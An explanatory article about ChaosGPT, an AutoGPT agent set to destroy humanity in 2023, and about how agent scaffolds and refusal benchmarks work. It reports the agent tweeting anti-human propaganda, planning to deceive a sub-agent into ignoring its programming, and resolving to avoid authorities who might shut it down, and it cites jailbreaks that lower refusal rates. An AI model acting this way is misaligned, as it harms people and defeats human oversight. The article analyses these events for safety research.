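# ChaosGPT and other public attempts to set destructive AI agents loose

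## What kind of AI agent was used?

ChaosGPT was an AI agent that an anonymous person started in April 2023 with the goal of destroying humanity. It ran on AutoGPT, a free program released on 30 March 2023. The agent searched the web and posted on Twitter, and there is no record of it achieving anything more. Its operator shared the run publicly online.

An agent of this kind is built around a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that takes in text and returns more text. GPT-4, which OpenAI released about two weeks before AutoGPT appeared, is one such model. By itself, it cannot open a web page, save a file or send a message. It also keeps nothing from one request to the next. A chat with it feels continuous only because the chat program resends the earlier conversation each time.

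The model itself can only write down what should happen next. Ordinary code reads that reply, carries out the step it names, and sends the model a description of the outcome with a request for another step. Together they can work through a task that takes dozens of steps, with nobody typing in between. The code around the model is called the scaffold. *LLM-powered Autonomous Agents* (Weng, 2023) sorts what a scaffold adds into planning (cutting a large task into small ones), memory (keeping notes outside the model) and tools (ways of acting on something other than text). What such an agent could do to the world depends mostly on its tools, since planning and memory only produce and store text.

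### One cycle, with a story about flowers

The operator, the person who started the agent and paid for it, began a run by typing in a name, a one-sentence description and up to five goals. The name and description made up the agent's persona. Operators could also have the model write the name, description and goals. Grootendorst's *Decoding Auto-GPT* shows GPT-4 turning a request for a vegan chocolate recipe into an agent named RecipeGPT with its own list of goals.

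The fullest worked example is *Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt*, a post on OpenAI's forum. For it, a developer pieced together the text that AutoGPT sends to the model and spent a night feeding it to GPT-4 by hand. The persona was Story-GPT, an AI that writes stories, and the only goal was a short story about flowers. Because the developer stood in for the program, the exchange is a reconstruction, not a log of AutoGPT running, but it follows the program closely enough to show each step.

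The scaffold puts the operator's entries inside a long block of text that is the same for every user. AutoGPT's developers used this block to list the available commands, tell the model to work without human help, and warn it that only about 4,000 words would fit in its short-term memory. They also asked for simple strategies with "no legal complications". The date and time, any notes from earlier steps, and a request to choose the next command come after this block. *AutoGPT's Prompt* (2023) reproduces a prompt from 18 April that has this layout.

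The model's reply has to follow a fixed form. Story-GPT's reply began with a thought (a short story about flowers was needed) and the reasoning behind it (the user had set that task). It then gave a seven-step plan, from reading up on the meanings of flowers to posting the finished story on Twitter with a cover picture. The plan was followed by a criticism (a caution against plagiarism and clichés) and a one-line summary for the operator. The reply ended with a single command, a Google search for types of flowers and their meanings.

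The order of the form matters because a language model writes from beginning to end, so the reasons it has already written influence the command that follows. Weng traces the idea to ReAct, a method that alternates written thoughts with actions and observations. In its developers' tests, ReAct did better than a version without written thoughts on both knowledge questions and decision-making tasks. The forum developer also ran into problems after removing the reasoning from AutoGPT's form, but was not convinced that the criticism was needed.

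Up to this point the model has only written text. The scaffold now extracts the command from the reply and runs it. Extracting the command was not trivial, because models make formatting mistakes that can leave it unreadable to the scaffold. Weng notes that much of AutoGPT's code was for parsing the replies.

In the flower run, the search produced a list of roses and their meanings, such as white for innocence and yellow for jealousy. The scaffold adds the result to the next prompt, together with the model's previous reply, and the cycle starts again. In its second reply, the model issued a command to start a sub-agent, a second model instance with one small job. It named the sub-agent Idea Generator and instructed it to sum up a possible story in one sentence. A sub-agent received only what the first model wrote in its instructions, so the list of roses was not passed on automatically. The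 developer patched the command to include the list, and the sub-agent then returned a plot about a woman remembering her first love in a garden of white roses.

The loop ends when the model issues the command for a finished task, when the operator stops the program, or when the money runs out in the operator's account for the API, the paid connection through which AutoGPT reaches GPT-4. The loop works the same way whatever the goal is. The goal field that held the flower story accepts any sentence, and ChaosGPT's operator typed a different one.

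### Tools, stored notes and continuous mode

The April 2023 prompt listed twenty commands the model could use. One ran a Google search, and another opened a web page and searched it for the answer to a question. Five handled files, and four started, messaged, listed and deleted sub-agents, which ran on GPT-3.5, an older and cheaper model. The model could also copy a code repository, have code analysed or improved, write tests for it, and run a Python file. The other four commands were for making an image, sending a tweet, doing nothing and shutting down.

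Most of these commands are narrow. A search returns text, a tweet posts text, and the commands that relied on outside services worked only after the operator supplied accounts and keys. The command to run Python made the list open-ended, at least in principle, because a program can do whatever the computer and its connections allow. This is why Kahn (2023) listed cyberattacks and fraud among the possible uses of such agents in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* How far an agent got with this command depended on whether the model could write a working program.

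The sub-agents mostly did not make the system more powerful. The forum developer pointed out that a sub-agent could make no decision that the main model could not have made itself. In a stripped-down replacement for AutoGPT, the developer removed the calls between agents, which cut requests to the model by roughly half.

AutoGPT stored notes outside the model because the model keeps nothing between requests and each request can hold only so much text. As Grootendorst describes it, the scaffold turns the text of each step into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists, and saves it in a database. Later it searches the database for earlier steps, and GPT-4 summarises the results for the next prompt. On the first cycle there is nothing to summarise, so the prompt has the words "I was created" in place of a summary. According to the README,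 the introductory file published with the code, the program wiped the stored notes at every start unless the operator used one particular database and changed a setting, so the notes were less durable than the phrase "long-term memory" in the project's list of features suggests.

Unlike the rest of the agent, the model ran on OpenAI's computers instead of the operator's. OpenAI charged for every request and could refuse to serve a customer. Nathan Benaich, an investor in AI companies, told Kahn that agents of this kind might later run on free open models as capable as GPT-4, which did not yet exist in April 2023.

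In its normal setting, AutoGPT stopped after each step so that the operator could approve the next command, approve several in advance, type feedback, or quit. ChaosGPT's operator switched on continuous mode, which removed this stop. The maintainers advised against the mode in the README, calling it "potentially dangerous" and adding that the agent might "run forever or carry out actions you would not usually authorize". They kept the same wording in the later user guide. The warning also appeared early in the project. The LessWrong forum post *auto gpt open sourced disaster* quotes it next to what looks like an earlier description of AutoGPT, in which the program's purpose was to run businesses and increase net worth.

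The warning fits an operator who wants something harmless and gets something else. In The New Atlantis' *Why I Fired My AI Agent*, Clayton O'Dell, a computer science student, described a mild case. He asked AutoGPT to find a well-rated restaurant in Lyon with a table for two. By his account, the agent also used his email address to book one without being asked, though he mentions no confirmation from the restaurant. He learned about continuous mode only afterwards, so the program had presumably been waiting for his approval as it went, but approval is a weak check when a person keeps pressing the same key. O'Dell deleted everything he had downloaded. His bill for a couple of hours came to less than 20 cents. The maintainers' warning that the program was expensive to run can still be true, since the cost depends on the model and grows with the length of the run.

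### Safety training

The model inside an agent is usually trained to refuse some requests, a restraint that the scaffold lacks. After teaching a model to continue text, developers such as OpenAI train it further on sample answers that people write and rate, which shifts it towards the answers the raters preferred. Raters mark down help with weapons or crime, so the model learns to refuse such requests. It tends to refuse but doesn't always, because its response depends on the text it is given, and it may refuse one version of a request and comply with another. An agent sends the model a new request at every cycle, so the model can refuse or comply each time. Weng reports a test in which Boiko and colleagues asked a different agent, built for chemistry, to make known chemical weapons. It complied with four of eleven requests and refused the other seven, two based on the request alone and five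 only after searching the web. Eleven requests are too few to estimate a reliable rate, but the test shows that an agent can refuse partway through a task as well as at the start. AutoGPT's own code had no comparable restraint beyond the line about legal complications.

### BabyAGI, and how fast AutoGPT spread

BabyAGI, the other well-known agent program of that spring, worked from a to-do list. Belcic and Stryker, in *What is BabyAGI?*, break its loop into three stages. One request to the model carries out the task at the top of the list, the next proposes new tasks based on the result, and another reorders the list by priority. A database stores the results for later use. The README of *babyagi* calls this an infinite loop. The original version did not act on its answers. If the task was to email a customer, it produced text about emailing a customer. Other developers soon made versions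 that could act. In one of the episodes that resemble ChaosGPT, an agent with a goal about paperclips ran on BabyAGI.

Neither program came from a large AI company. Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of Significant Gravitas, a small Edinburgh firm with roots in video games, wrote AutoGPT and uploaded it on 30 March 2023. Yohei Nakajima, who made BabyAGI, was a partner at a Seattle venture capital firm and told Kahn that he was mainly an investor and new to GitHub, the website where programmers share code. The blogger thezvi adds in *On AutoGPT* that Nakajima had GPT-4 write the code. So turning a language model into an agent took modest skill, and running somebody else's agent took even less. The idea of giving an agent a Twitter account also predated ChaosGPT. In AutoGPT's README, the maintainers invited readers to follow Entrepreneur-GPT's account, which they presented as the AI's own.

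By mid-April, about two weeks after its release, AutoGPT topped GitHub's list of trending projects, and thezvi described it as number one on the site. Around July 2023, Grootendorst counted more than 140,000 stars (bookmarks from users who like a project), which made it one of GitHub's highest-ranked projects. Stars measure attention, though, and are weak evidence of use. In April, thezvi had looked for things AutoGPT had actually accomplished and found next to nothing.

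### Which episodes belong with ChaosGPT

The program was so popular that someone was likely to give it a goal like ChaosGPT's, and others have since done something similar. An episode is the same kind of attempt if the system is an agent that acts in a loop with tools, its operator deliberately gave it a destructive goal, and the operator made the attempt public.

Chatbots that criminals sell to one another don't count as agents, because they only write a fraudulent email or malicious code when a customer asks, and the customer does the rest. Covert attacks don't count as public attempts, even when the attacker uses a capable agent and is serious about the instructions, because hiding an attack is quite different from seeking an audience for it. Accidents don't count as attempts because nobody intended them, whether they are as small as O'Dell's unrequested dinner booking or much larger.

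The test of purpose is harder to apply in some cases. thezvi worried that an operator might tell an agent to end world hunger and get a catastrophe because the agent interpreted the instruction in some terrible way. That would be an accident, because the operator meant well. The paperclip run counts, but as a borderline case. Making paperclips is harmless in itself, but the goal comes from a well-known thought experiment in which an AI destroys humanity to make more of them, and an operator who picks it for that reason has effectively chosen a destructive goal. The operator's sincerity is not part of the test, because the agent receives the same instruction to end the world whether the operator means it as a joke, as a warning or in earnest.

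## What did ChaosGPT do?

The operator made ChaosGPT public on 5 April 2023, six days after AutoGPT's release, with a screen recording on YouTube and a Twitter account in the agent's name. Know Your Meme, a site that documents internet fads, gives the video's title as *ChaosGPT: Empowering GPT with Internet and Memory to Destroy Humanity*. The press coverage mentions no published logs, so anyone reconstructing the run has to work from that recording, a second video, the tweets, and articles by journalists who looked at them.

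That video probably appeared on 5 April, the date given by Know Your Meme and Republic World's *What is ChaosGPT, the evil twin of AutoGPT*. Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to 'Destroy Humanity'* (2023) says the operator posted it "yesterday", and Know Your Meme dates the Vice article to 7 April, which would put the video on the 6th. But the file names of Vice's screenshots carry the date 6 April, so the reporter was probably writing that day. The tweets also suggest the 5th. Twitter encodes the time of posting in each tweet's ID, and the ID of the tweet linked in The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* gives 13:36 UTC on 5 April.

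### The persona and the five goals

The operator filled in the same fields that produced Story-GPT and its flower story. They named the agent ChaosGPT, described it as a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI", and used all five goal slots. The first goal was to destroy humanity and the second was to dominate the world. The third was to spread chaos and destruction, the fourth was to control people by manipulating them, and the fifth was to "attain immortality".

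The list in Inquirer Technology's *ChaosGPT 'Wants To Destroy Humanity'* suggests that at least some of the goals came with a sentence of explanation. The AI was to enjoy chaos for its own amusement. It was to control people's emotions through social media and other channels until its followers carried out its plans. Immortality meant that it would continue to exist, copy itself and evolve. Some of what reporters later took for the agent's own idea was already in these explanations.

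The goals also conflict, since an AI that had destroyed humanity would have nobody left to control. AutoGPT's standard text doesn't specify which goal comes first. None of the five goals has an end point that a program could check, so the agent was unlikely ever to report the task finished.

Before the loop began, AutoGPT displayed its warning about continuous mode and asked for a yes or no. According to Republic World, the operator typed "y". If the video is a fair record, nobody approved the individual steps after that.

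### The first plan and the search

The first video runs for roughly 25 minutes and shows the model's justification for every step. The model first wrote that it needed to find the most destructive weapons available to humans so that it could plan how to use them for chaos, destruction and dominance, "and eventually immortality", but it did not explain how a weapon would lead to immortality.

Futurism, a technology news site, reproduced the agent's next plan, which was to search Google for "most destructive weapons", analyse the results, write an article about them, and then design strategies for including the weapons in its long-term planning. Under the heading "criticism", the model added that it would need help from other GPT systems.

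Very little of this plan concerns destroying anything. A language model with a browser and some file commands can search, summarise and write an article on any subject, and Story-GPT's plan had a similar structure. Only the step about designing strategies connects the weapons to the goal, and it doesn't specify a weapon, who owns it or how to get it. Even the remark about needing other GPT systems probably comes from AutoGPT's standard text, which lists GPT-3.5 agents among the resources available for simple tasks.

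The search turned up a news article about the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear bomb that the Soviet Union tested in 1961 and the most powerful weapon ever detonated. The agent saved what it found.

ChaosGPT came no closer to a weapon than looking up the name of a bomb. Futurism wrote that the agent was "attempting to source nukes", and Vice concluded that it saw inciting a nuclear war as the easiest route to human extinction. Both claims go beyond the steps the articles describe. Neither outlet reports the agent trying to find out who holds nuclear weapons today, contacting anyone about one, or taking any step towards starting a war.

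### The first tweets

After finding the Tsar Bomba, the agent planned to tweet about it "to attract followers who are interested in destructive weapons", according to output quoted by Vice. In the resulting tweet, which Know Your Meme identifies as the account's earliest, the agent called the bomb "the most powerful nuclear device ever created", asked what would happen "if I got my hands on one", and ended with hashtags for chaos, destruction and domination.

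The Decoder traced the reasoning behind the account's other tweet that day. The model wrote that it would need more power before it could have such a powerful weapon, and that the best way to get power was to manipulate people, within the law, starting on Twitter. It planned to claim that humanity was the most destructive and selfish creature on Earth, because this would stir people's emotions and make it easier to win them over to its violent plans.

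Following its plan, ChaosGPT tweeted that human beings are "among the most destructive and selfish creatures in existence", that "we" must eliminate them before they do more harm, and that it was committed to doing so. The tweet was unlikely to persuade anyone, since potential recruits would have had to agree that they should die, and it appeared under the name ChaosGPT. The Decoder called the strategy "not particularly subtle". When Vice first reported on the agent, the account had 19 followers, and the reporter considered the two tweets the agent's only effect on the world.

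ChaosGPT's replies proposed ending humanity by lawful means, using Twitter, because the prompt contained both the operator's goals and AutoGPT's standing request for "no legal complications". The model wrote replies that fitted both.

### The sub-agent that was for peace

Later in the first video, the agent started a sub-agent on GPT-3.5 and asked it for research on deadly weapons. The sub-agent replied that it was focused only on peace.

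The main model then wrote a plan to deceive the other model and told it to ignore its programming. This also failed, and ChaosGPT went back to searching Google by itself.

ChaosGPT had just started the sub-agent and written its instructions, and the sub-agent's talk of peace was a refusal. Know Your Meme counts the exchange among the agent's unsuccessful attempts at "recruiting other AI tools", and Vice also wrote of recruitment, but the word wrongly suggests two independent machines. The wording of the two requests, more than any difference in character, probably explains why one instance refused when the other had accepted the goal of destroying humanity.

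The attempt at deception is still the most interesting thing in the video. The operator had described the persona as manipulative, but as far as the reports show, nobody had told it to lie to a sub-agent. The model came up with the lie itself when a step failed, and it wrote the plan down in plain words. Its next move shows that it didn't need the sub-agent, though, since the main agent could look up weapons with its own search command. By refusing, the sub-agent withheld only its help and information that anyone could find with a search engine.

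### The second video

In a second video, the agent reviewed its goals and decided that control through manipulation was the more achievable one. Futurism quotes a new four-step plan. The agent would analyse the comments on its earlier tweets and reply with a tweet promoting its cause. It would then research manipulation techniques, and use social media and other channels to manipulate people's emotions and win them over.

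Little about this seems new, although the outlet presented it as a new tactic. The last step repeats the operator's fourth goal almost word for word, including the phrase "social media and other communication channels" from the list that Inquirer Technology printed. The model had also turned to manipulation in the reasoning that led to the first day's tweets. But the plan no longer included weapons. That was reasonable in a way, since the fourth goal was the only one of the five that the agent could pursue by producing text, which was nearly all it could do.

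The model criticized this plan too, writing that manipulating people's emotions could backfire and that its methods should be legal to avoid "legal complications that might interfere with my ultimate goal". It added that it should avoid exposing itself to human authorities who might shut it down.

This last piece of advice had no visible effect. Just after generating a warning against exposure, the agent continued to announce its plans on a public account under its own name while its operator filmed.

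From 9 April, the account tried to recruit internet personalities and replied to Twitter users who had commented. Its tone varied, and The Decoder quotes a rhyme that begins "I'm ChaosGPT, here to stay, / Destroying humans, night and day". No report names anyone who joined it, and it would be hard to tell a recruit from a person playing along.

### The audience

The counts below come from different days, and most of the apparent disagreement between articles comes from that.

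| What people counted | Number | When |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter followers | 19 | When Vice first wrote, on 6 or 7 April |
| Twitter followers | About 2,600 | 12 April |
| Views of the first video | Over 105,000 | When Inquirer Technology wrote |
| Views of the first video | Over 119,000 | A week after the video appeared, according to Know Your Meme |
| Likes on the Tsar Bomba tweet | Over 160 | Within a week, according to Know Your Meme |
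| Likes on the tweet about human beings | Over 400 | Within a week, according to Know Your Meme |

The like counts are the least certain of these numbers. Sources disagree about how many likes each tweet received, and a count means little without a date because it can keep rising while the tweet is up. Know Your Meme at least gives the period its figures cover.

The video about an AI trying to destroy the world, which the operator recorded and posted, drew far more people than the agent's tweets did. On 12 April, the first video had about 45 views for every follower of the agent's account. The steep growth in followers also came after news outlets had begun to write about the agent, so it is poor evidence that the tweets could attract anyone.

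### Everything that left the operator's computer

The reports describe no effects beyond these:

- The program sent requests to OpenAI's API, and OpenAI returned text and charged for it.
- The agent ran Google searches and read web pages that anyone can open.
- The Twitter account posted the two tweets of 5 April, then further ones that included replies to users and appeals to internet personalities.
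- The account followed one other account, OpenAI's official one.
- The operator's videos and the tweets attracted viewers, followers and news coverage, and Twitter suspended the account.

There are no reports that ChaosGPT bought anything, broke into anything, or reached a person with control over a weapon, or that any reader acted on its tweets. The files it saved stayed with the operator. So did its plan to win over the sub-agent, since both agents were instances of a model the operator was paying for.

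### How much was the program's own doing?

Even this short list may credit the agent with too much. The operator is anonymous and has an obvious interest in making the agent look dramatic. One outlet suggested that the operator was a musician, but the evidence is too thin to justify repeating the name. The operator edited the two videos, so viewers can't tell how many runs came before the one shown, whether the operator restarted a run that had made no progress, or what was cut.

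It is unclear which model ChaosGPT's main agent used. The Decoder reports that ChaosGPT ran on GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's official API. Outlook Business, an Indian business magazine, connects it with GPT-4, and Futurism quotes a description of AutoGPT as an attempt to make GPT-4 autonomous. The Decoder's account deserves somewhat more weight because it describes this particular run, while the other two describe AutoGPT in general. Outlook Business also wrongly credits AutoGPT to OpenAI. But the sub-agents ran on GPT-3.5 in any case, and a reporter could easily have confused their model with the main agent's. The video's description, as Know Your Meme reports it, mentions the OpenAI API and a modified version of AutoGPT but doesn't name the model.

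If ChaosGPT ran on the older GPT-3.5, its thin plans don't represent what the best public model at the time would have written.

### Could AutoGPT post to Twitter?

The word "modified" matters most for the tweets, the only messages the agent is supposed to have sent to the outside world. AutoGPT's history suggests that its command for sending a tweet did not exist yet when ChaosGPT ran, although that command is among the twenty that the developer on OpenAI's forum pieced together in *Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt*.

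The first numbered version in AutoGPT's repository, 0.1.0, is dated 12 April, a week after ChaosGPT's first tweets, so the operator must have used an unnumbered copy from the code's first six days. An undated early copy of the file that holds the standard text survives on Val Town, a site where programmers share code. It lists sixteen commands and is probably older than *AutoGPT's Prompt*, which a user recorded on 18 April, because it lacks the later text's commands for making images, running shell commands and doing nothing.

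Neither list has a command for Twitter. This is more striking in the list from 18 April, because one goal of that user's agent, Entrepreneur-GPT, was to grow its Twitter account.

The same text instructs the model to use only the commands on these lists. An agent without a tweet command could still, in principle, have written and run a Python program that posted to Twitter, but it would have needed the operator's account keys, and no report describes this happening. Twitter is also missing from the tools that Futurism lists from the first video, which are web browsing, reading and writing files, talking to other GPT agents, and running code.

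AutoGPT had a tweet command for a while, but its maintainers removed it in version 0.4.0, dated 5 June, and left Twitter to optional add-ons called plugins, as they announced in AutoGPT's bulletin. In the copy on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI software (*AutoGPT / autogpt /commands /twitter.py*), the command is a very short function that reads four account keys the operator must supply, logs in, posts the text it receives, and prints a line reporting success or an error, but can't read replies.

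The first tweets probably reached Twitter in one of two ways. The operator may have added a few lines of code like these, which would have been easy for anyone who could program a little and would fit the description of ChaosGPT as a modified AutoGPT. In that case, the agent would have posted the tweets itself. Or the operator may have copied the model's text into Twitter by hand, so that the agent wrote the tweets but a person sent them. The coverage doesn't show which happened.

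It is also unclear how the agent received the comments on its tweets for analysis, since AutoGPT's later command could not have fetched them. The operator may have written more code or pasted the comments in, or the agent may have opened its own Twitter page in the browser. The operator, rather than the agent, also seems to have followed OpenAI's account, since none of the lists has a command for following anyone.

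### Doubts on OpenAI's forum

Some programmers were unimpressed at the time. In the thread *ChaosGPT* on OpenAI's forum, one member, who was building a modified BabyAGI, asked, "Who's to say ChaosGPT is even running?" The member pointed out that anyone could run such an agent on a laptop, and thought that it would stop when the laptop was off and that its memory was in its sub-agents and disappeared with them. This was not quite right, since AutoGPT also kept notes in files and a database. Still, a Twitter account stays up whether or not a program is running behind it, so an active account didn't show that an agent was working day and night.

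The same member said the agent was more like a troll bot, a program that posts provocations online, than a hacker. It could post on any platform it had access to, but it had no special advantage in breaking into password-protected systems.

Others in *ChaosGPT* took it for comedy. One thought the agent was making all the classic mistakes of a villain, perhaps because language models learn from so much text about film and cartoon villains. Another said it should have been obvious that it was a joke, because the account even posted its secret reasoning.

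Nobody in the thread offers evidence that the operator faked anything, and there are reasons to think the text on the screen was real. The advice about avoiding "legal complications" uses AutoGPT's own phrase in a place where someone inventing an evil AI would be unlikely to put it. The sub-agent's refusal would also be an odd thing to script for a villain. Above all, faking the text would have taken more work than running AutoGPT, which could produce pages of villainous reasoning on request and, as O'Dell found, could cost very little for a short run.

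The safest reading is that a model did write the plans, searches and tweets, in response to an operator who had supplied the character, the goals and in one case nearly the exact wording of the plan. AutoGPT supplied the format of the replies and the concern about legality. That leaves the model with the choice of the Tsar Bomba as a topic, the phrasing of the tweets, and the attempt to trick the sub-agent. Only the operator knows whether the model also posted the tweets, and whether it ran without help between the moments the operator chose to show.

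## Why did the model accept the goal of destroying humanity?

In the published footage, the main agent accepted the goal of destroying humanity without objecting, while a sub-agent refused the much smaller job of researching deadly weapons. Nobody has published the exact text the main model received, so any explanation has to rely on AutoGPT's standard text, the replies that reporters quoted, and later experiments with other models. The footage is also a biased sample, since a refusal at the first step would have left the operator with no video to post. The run shows that the model could accept the goal, but not that it usually would.

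### Did the operator bypass a safety filter?

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks et al., 2023) states that the project "bypassed the AI's safety filters". This suggests that someone disabled or tricked a protection, but there is little evidence of that. According to The Decoder, the program used GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's official API, the ordinary route for AutoGPT users. No report describes the operator tampering with the model, and its files were on OpenAI's computers, out of the operator's reach. The sub-agent's refusal also shows that safety training still had some effect.

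The operator did write a persona, and a persona can lead a model to produce text it would otherwise decline to write. "Bypassed" might be fair in that looser sense, but only if the model would have resisted somewhat without one.

### The villain as a role

AutoGPT's prompt begins by telling the model who it is, so the model read that it was a destroyer before it read any task. Destroying humanity was then part of the role it was continuing, much as writing stories was for Story-GPT. The rhymes and the villain's speeches fit this explanation. The sub-agent received a request for research, and no report mentions it being given a villain's persona.

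There is some evidence that safety training works against such roles. *Can LLMs Threaten Human Survival?* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which advanced models portrayed characters less faithfully the less moral the characters were, and had the most trouble with deceitful and manipulative traits. But that research is about how well a model plays a villain, and a model can play one badly without refusing the part.

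### Steps that are harmless on their own

A model that judged each step separately would have found little to refuse in ChaosGPT's first hour. ChaosGPT searched for powerful bombs, but students do that too. In *How Brittle is Agent Safety?*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025) similarly label a search for public information as harmless, even when a later step in the task misuses the results. Under their rules, the search that led ChaosGPT to the Tsar Bomba would not be a harmful step.

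This can't be the whole explanation, because the sub-agent refused a request that was about as harmless as the search. The main model also received the five goals at every cycle, so it had the information it needed to object. Ma and colleagues found that recognising harm doesn't always lead a model to refuse. When they asked models beforehand whether the test tasks could cause harm, the models' estimates were above 99%, yet most of the models still carried out a large share of those tasks.

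### A form with a space for a command

AutoGPT's standard prompt made refusing awkward. It told the model to make its decisions "independently without seeking user assistance", to use only the listed commands, and to reply only in the fixed form. These instructions left no place for asking the operator a question or saying no. The scaffold couldn't have read a refusal written in ordinary sentences.

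The model could still have refused within the form, either by writing its objection in the thoughts field and choosing the command to do nothing, or by shutting the run down and giving a reason. ChaosGPT's version may have allowed only the shutdown, since the early copy of the prompt on Val Town lacks the command to do nothing.

The sub-agent had no such form to fill in. In the flower run recorded in *Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt*, the sub-agent received a request in plain language and replied with a plain sentence. If ChaosGPT's sub-agent worked the same way, it could write a refusal as easily as any other answer, as a chatbot can. I think this difference, together with the missing persona, is the most likely reason the two instances responded differently.

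### Why ChaosGPT wanted to stay within the law

AutoGPT's standard instruction to have "no legal complications" probably explains most of the agent's odd respect for the law. *AutoGPT's Prompt* records the same words for Entrepreneur-GPT, an agent with business goals, so ChaosGPT's operator most likely passed them on without thinking.

Safety training may also have pushed the agent towards lawful methods, but training alone probably wouldn't have produced the phrase "legal complications" in its plans. The sentence of the standard text containing that phrase also included an instruction to play to its strengths as a language model, which may partly explain why it settled on searching, writing and tweeting.

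### What AgentHarm measured

The first broad test of whether agents carry out malicious requests came a year and a half after ChaosGPT. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) contains 110 openly malicious tasks in eleven categories, including fraud, cybercrime and harassment, and 440 tasks when variants are counted. Each task needs between two and eight tools. The tools are simulated, so a search returns prepared results and no email is actually sent. Human-written checklists give partial credit for each part of a task that the agent completes, and the harm score is the average across tasks. Every task also has a harmless version, which shows how well a model does when it has nothing to refuse.

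These are the results for six of the fifteen models when the researchers simply asked, with no attempt to get around the safety training:

| Model | Malicious tasks refused | Harm score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.8% | 62.2% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 1.1% | 82.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 22.0% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 48.9% | 48.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.4% | 15.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.2% | 13.5% |

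In the researchers' tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused fewer than 1% of tasks. They used a later version than ChaosGPT could have run on, and their tasks were specific crimes rather than the destruction of humanity. Still, if The Decoder is right about the model, its acceptance of the goal is unsurprising, and a persona would have had very little resistance to overcome, so the sub-agent's refusal is more surprising than the acceptance.

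They also rewrote many of the tasks so that a chatbot could answer in a single reply without tools, and all four models they tested refused the chat versions more often. GPT-4o refused 72.7% of the chat versions and 50.0% of the agent versions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 95.5% and 88.6%, respectively. GPT-3.5 was not among the four, so this supports the chatbot explanation of the sub-agent's behavior only indirectly.

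The effect of AutoGPT's format is harder to predict because it required both a command and the reasoning behind it, and those two requirements had opposite effects in these tests. Requiring a tool call lowered the refusal rate from 48.9% to 40.5% for GPT-4o and from 83.7% to 63.3% for Claude 3 Haiku. Asking for reasoning before each action raised the refusal rate to 61.7% for GPT-4o and 93.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

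AutoGPT's developers could have put more safety instructions in the prompt than the line about legal complications. When Andriushchenko and colleagues added a short instruction to refuse malicious or illegal requests, GPT-4o's refusal rate rose to 82.6%, and Mistral Large 2's rose from 1.1% to 32.7%.

### Does safety training for chat carry over to tools?

Andriushchenko and colleagues suspected that developers had focused refusal training on chat, and that it carried over poorly to agents. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested this on five open-weight models. They wrote harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law, and posed each one both as plain chat and with tools available. Depending on the model, between 10% and 52% of the requests it refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call. Command R 7B had the best result, calling a tool on only 11%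 of harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe.

The comparison is imperfect because the versions with tools also named the tools, which changed the wording along with the setting. Gupta and colleagues therefore looked inside the models for a pattern of activity that accompanies refusal. In four of the five, the pattern was weaker when tools were available. Restoring it to its chat level prevented only some of the unsafe calls, mostly by stopping the model from calling any tool. The weaker refusal signal seems to be only part of the cause.

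Refusals learned in chat can sometimes carry over to an agent's actions. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports that further training on plain-text refusals, with no tool calls among the examples, made harmful tool calls rarer in three models. The rate fell by 61.5 percentage points in Mistral-Nemo-12B, 54.8 in Hermes-3 and 19.6 in Llama-3.1-8B. In the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, the training also reduced harmless tool use. These results come from single pilot runs.

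### Refusal rates since 2025

Ma and colleagues gave eight models 375 harmful tasks that varied in length and in how well their purpose was hidden. GPT-5 refused 77.9%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 39.5%, and the small open-weight model Qwen3-32B 16.0%. The models refused less often as the purpose became harder to see. Length had no consistent effect, and some agents looked safer on long tasks only because they couldn't complete them. ChaosGPT's operator did not hide the harmful purpose, so this kind of request would have been the easiest for a newer model to recognise.

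The models also differed in when they refused. About three quarters of GPT-5's refusals came after it had started work, and on average it completed about 14% of a task's harmful steps. Qwen3-32B almost never stopped partway and completed 79%. The ability to stop partway matters most for an agent like ChaosGPT, whose early steps are harmless.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tests them on malicious agent tasks before each release. *Hardening the Agentic Perimeter*, a blog post about Claude Opus 4.6, lists refusal rates for tasks in which the model operates a computer in a closed test environment: 88.3% for Opus 4.6, 88.4% for Opus 4.5, 86.1% for Sonnet 4.5 and 77.7% for Haiku 4.5. These figures are second-hand and come from different tasks than AgentHarm's, so they don't show how much Claude has improved since 2024.

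Newer models don't always refuse more. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports the opposite pattern. When tested as an agent without the safeguards that the company adds in production, the model helped with legitimate security work more often than any other model compared, and refused malicious requests least often.

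### What refusal can and cannot stop

With a hosted model, the provider can back up the model's refusals. Anthropic found in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on the company's chat site, where the model's standing instructions cover safety, than through the API without any standing instructions. ChaosGPT's operator used an API, where the customer writes those instructions. Providers can also screen requests separately from the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model in two forms. Fable, the public form, has classifiers, which are programs that block certain requests about biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser limits, and only vetted users have direct access to it. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company kept this arrangement for the 5.2 versions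 in November 2026.

These layers matter because attacks can get past a model's refusals. With one reusable attack text, Andriushchenko and colleagues cut GPT-4o's refusal rate from 48.9% to 13.6% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 85.2% to 16.7%. The agents remained competent under the attack. On the tasks it no longer refused, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.9%, almost the same as on the harmless versions of the tasks. But a provider that notices such an attack can change the model, add a filter or close the account.

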